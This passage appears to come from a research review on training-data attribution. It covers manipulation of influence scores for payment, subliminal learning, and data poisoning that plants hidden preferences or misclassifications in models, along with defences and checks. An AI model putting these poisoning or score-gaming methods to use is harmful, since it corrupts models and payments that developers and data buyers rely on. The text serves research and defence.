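Most of the known oddities therefore come from incomplete measurements, which more exact derivatives would not fix. The weakening behaviours could have both causes, since their rewards came from one training step, while the final models trained for about 76 steps. Wrong scores may also be more common than the table suggests, because they often just stop a generator from improving, which is harder to notice than a page of nonsense.

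Incomplete measurements are a problem for other rewards too. For example, the generator rewarded by the language classifier collapsed into repetition. A classifier can label text as Spanish even when the text isn't useful Spanish.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found problems at the two ends of an influence ranking of fine-tuning data, which contain the examples that optimization targets. They studied abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. For four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they used EK-FAC to find the 2.5% of examples predicted to most encourage abstention and the 2.5% predicted to most discourage it. Doubling the weight of these examples or deleting them had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, even though the data order was the same in every run. Other weights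 produced no consistent pattern either.

Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of their data, and their removals worked every time, so the size of the change can't explain the difference. The failure may be partly due to the measurement, because Luo and colleagues scored examples by the probability of 300 prepared abstentions but judged the models by how often they abstained on other questions.

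Rewriting the responses in the selected examples worked much better than changing the examples' weights. Models abstained more when trained on responses rewritten as abstentions and less when trained on responses rewritten as attempted answers. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting random examples. The ranking had identified examples whose content affected abstention, even though it failed to predict the effect of changing their weights.

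### Manipulating scores for payment

People can also deliberately optimize data to raise a score. Some proposals call for paying data providers according to their influence scores, which would give providers a reason to raise the scores without improving the data.

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) models a developer who buys data regularly. For each test example, the 100 most influential training examples earn a fixed payment. In most of the image experiments, a dishonest provider supplies about 1% of the data. The provider can make only small changes to real examples and never sees the other providers' data, the model's parameters or the scores.

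The researchers tested two levels of knowledge:

- A provider who knew what kind of data the developer used and how the developer trained the model could raise their share of the payments to between 2.1 and 4.6 times its original level.
- A provider who could only query the previous model for predictions reached between 1.9 and 6.4 times the original share. This included a small text model, where the share rose 2.6-fold.

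The second method works because unusual examples tend to get high scores. An example that a model predicts badly has a large gradient, which the inverse-Hessian formula multiplies directly. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect in two experiments but raised the share by about a third in another, so some of the smallest gains may be partly noise.

The first method optimized the simple gradient dot product, but it also raised payments when the developer used the inverse-Hessian formula, TRAK or Data Shapley. Different attribution methods share some weaknesses, so agreement between two of them is not an independent check.

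The sellers in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) need even less. They change only their own data, don't cooperate and don't know the exact valuation algorithm. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) reports that participants who train a model jointly can manipulate attribution without making the shared model worse, so a buyer who checks only the model's accuracy would miss the manipulation.

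Whoever trains the model can manipulate scores without touching the data. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, tested this on simple classifiers that used features from a pretrained image network. They trained altered models to make a randomly chosen example rank first. This worked for 64% to 88% of the examples and lowered accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. They also proved that in some cases no model of this type can move a given example to the top.

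A second application uses influence scores to set example weights that are meant to make a later model fairer. Yadav and colleagues multiplied all the parameters of the first model by a constant, which changed the scores but not the model's predicted classes. The gap in how often the later model favoured different groups grew by up to 16 percentage points.

Two suggested defences are cryptographic proof that the training was honest and a check that the parameters are at a minimum of the training loss, as the formula assumes. Exact scores require a record of the training run, so an auditor with the data and code could also repeat the run and compare the final parameters. This would not help if the agreed training procedure were designed to favour someone.

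Copying is harder to rule out. In the dataset 1, 2, 9, a provider who submits the 9 twice gets two scores of 0.94, or 1.88 in total, instead of one score of 1.67. In a large dataset, two copies together score nearly twice as much as one. These scores are correct, since both copies affect the mean, but the provider has contributed nothing new.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, show that Shapley values have a similar weakness. Suppose a model is worth 1 if it has data from both A and B, and 0 otherwise. Each provider receives 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, each of the three accounts receives 1/3, so A collects 2/3. They prove that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also make using several accounts unprofitable.

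One defence against providers who submit copies of their data is to group copies and near-copies and value each group as one unit. In synthetic classification tasks, providers who submitted copies under several names earned 1.74 times the honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times under the grouped version. Grouping by similarity can't catch a provider who divides a dataset into unrelated parts, because that requires evidence about who owns the accounts.

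### Harmless-looking data with hidden effects

Data can also change a model in ways a reader would not expect. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, researchers tell one language model to love cats, for example, and then have it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on the numbers sometimes develops the same preference, although the data never mention cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists cases in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in small open models from Alibaba and Google. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the effect to LoRA, so the effect may depend strongly on how the second model is trained.

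This can happen without anyone optimizing the numbers. DPG, by contrast, selects texts for a chosen effect, such as the "67" image hidden in ordinary-looking paraphrases. Thrush and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same control to plant biases or other behaviours through training data.

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used approximate influence scores to alter existing training data instead of writing new texts. In the main experiment, they tried to make a small image classifier assign a particular picture to a chosen class. They changed 100 of the 45,000 training pictures, about 0.2%, in ways a person could not see. The probability of the chosen class rose in all 2,000 tests, by 23 percentage points on average. The share of tests in which the classifier picked the chosen class rose from 10% to 37%.

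The classifier retrained on the altered pictures only during the last of its ten passes over the data. The effect generally shrank when retraining started earlier, as expected if the linear prediction becomes less accurate over a longer run. Pictures altered for one type of network sometimes affected another, but weakly and unevenly.

The results for language were much weaker. Rosser and colleagues tried to make an 8-million-parameter model trained on children's stories replace one animal with another. The probabilities usually moved in the intended direction, but the most likely word changed at only about 0.1% of the positions. The altered stories also looked suspicious, since about a tenth of the tokens were different and the published example is full of misplaced words. The researchers found no good evidence that such attacks would survive full pretraining or later fine-tuning. The attacker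 also needs complete access to a similar model, but a publicly released one can serve this purpose.

Exact metagradients have produced a much larger effect on images. Engstrom and colleagues used them to alter training pictures and cut a classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. They measured this accuracy after retraining on the altered pictures, so the metagradients remained useful while the researchers optimized against them. The result doesn't show that exact scores would do better than *Infusion*'s approximate ones at the same task, because the two attacks had different aims and altered different amounts of data.

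### Can attribution detect such data?

A defender has to guess which measurement the attacker chose. Ranking training examples by their effect on test accuracy, for example, may not help find the ones that cause a hidden preference for cats. Attribution is most useful after someone has noticed the unwanted behaviour and can measure it.

Data attribution doesn't always find the cause of a model's behavior. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) used EK-FAC to look for the training data behind two hidden preferences in a 3-billion-parameter model, and concluded that filtering by score is unreliable. The scores did contain some information, since training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens produced the same effect as training on the whole dataset. Training on each tenth of the examples separately gave an effect that fell almost steadily from the highest-scoring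 tenth to the lowest, but even the highest tenth had much less effect than the full dataset. Part of the cause was therefore spread over many examples, so removing the highest-scoring ones would not necessarily remove it.

Results on deliberately poisoned data are also mixed. *Delta-Influence* reports that EK-FAC and TRAK often fail to trace abnormal behaviour to the poisoned examples, and proposes a modified method. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) finds unusually large scores for poisoned examples in a model that summarizes documents. The paper uses the scores only as a first filter, keeping the 20% of examples with the largest absolute scores and then checking their meaning.

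That second check is essential. If 0.2% of a dataset is poisoned, as in the *Infusion* experiment, and every poisoned example is in the top 20%, then 99% of the examples in that top 20% are still not poisoned. A filter for large scores could also miss an effect that comes from thousands of texts that each contribute a little, which is how DPG's datasets may work.

Better measurements may help. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) attributes a behaviour to training data through a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept, instead of through individual test answers. This method was better at identifying the data behind unintended behaviours, although someone still has to choose the concept. Simple approximations of it worked at least as well as standard influence functions and ran more than 20 times as fast.

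Rosser and colleagues suggest looking for anomalous influence scores, recording where data came from, and training models so that no small group of documents has too much influence. Recording the data's origin has the advantage of not requiring anyone to guess the attacker's aim.

### Checking an optimized dataset

The most direct check is to train a fresh copy of the target model on the finished dataset and take the measurement. This tests the effect of the whole change to the data, not just the slope, so it would catch the error in the repetition example. The training run should be as long as the intended one, because rewards from a single step gave good results over 150 steps in the language experiments but not over 96 steps in the norm experiment.

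The retraining should also use several new seeds, because a ranking that is nearly perfect for one run may be useless for another. One or two runs per dataset are enough to detect an improvement several times larger than the variation between seeds, but smaller improvements need more runs. Texts from the untrained generator are a good control for the effect of extra training.

Training with another optimizer or model shows whether the effect depends on details of the run that produced the rewards. The pictures that Engstrom and colleagues altered kept about 70% of their effect when a standard classifier trained on them, while *Infusion*'s pictures lost much of their effect on a different type of network. Thrush and colleagues tried their texts on only one other model, which was closely related to the one that supplied the rewards.

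These tests all repeat the measurement that the generator optimized, so they would not reveal whether that measurement is incomplete. Finding out requires measurements that played no part in the rewards, such as a judge of the language, a check of the facts or the model's behaviour in open conversation. These stay independent only while nobody uses them to choose between generators. The researchers who stopped their generators early because the target behaviours had begun to weaken were already selecting on those behaviours, so a final test would need new questions.
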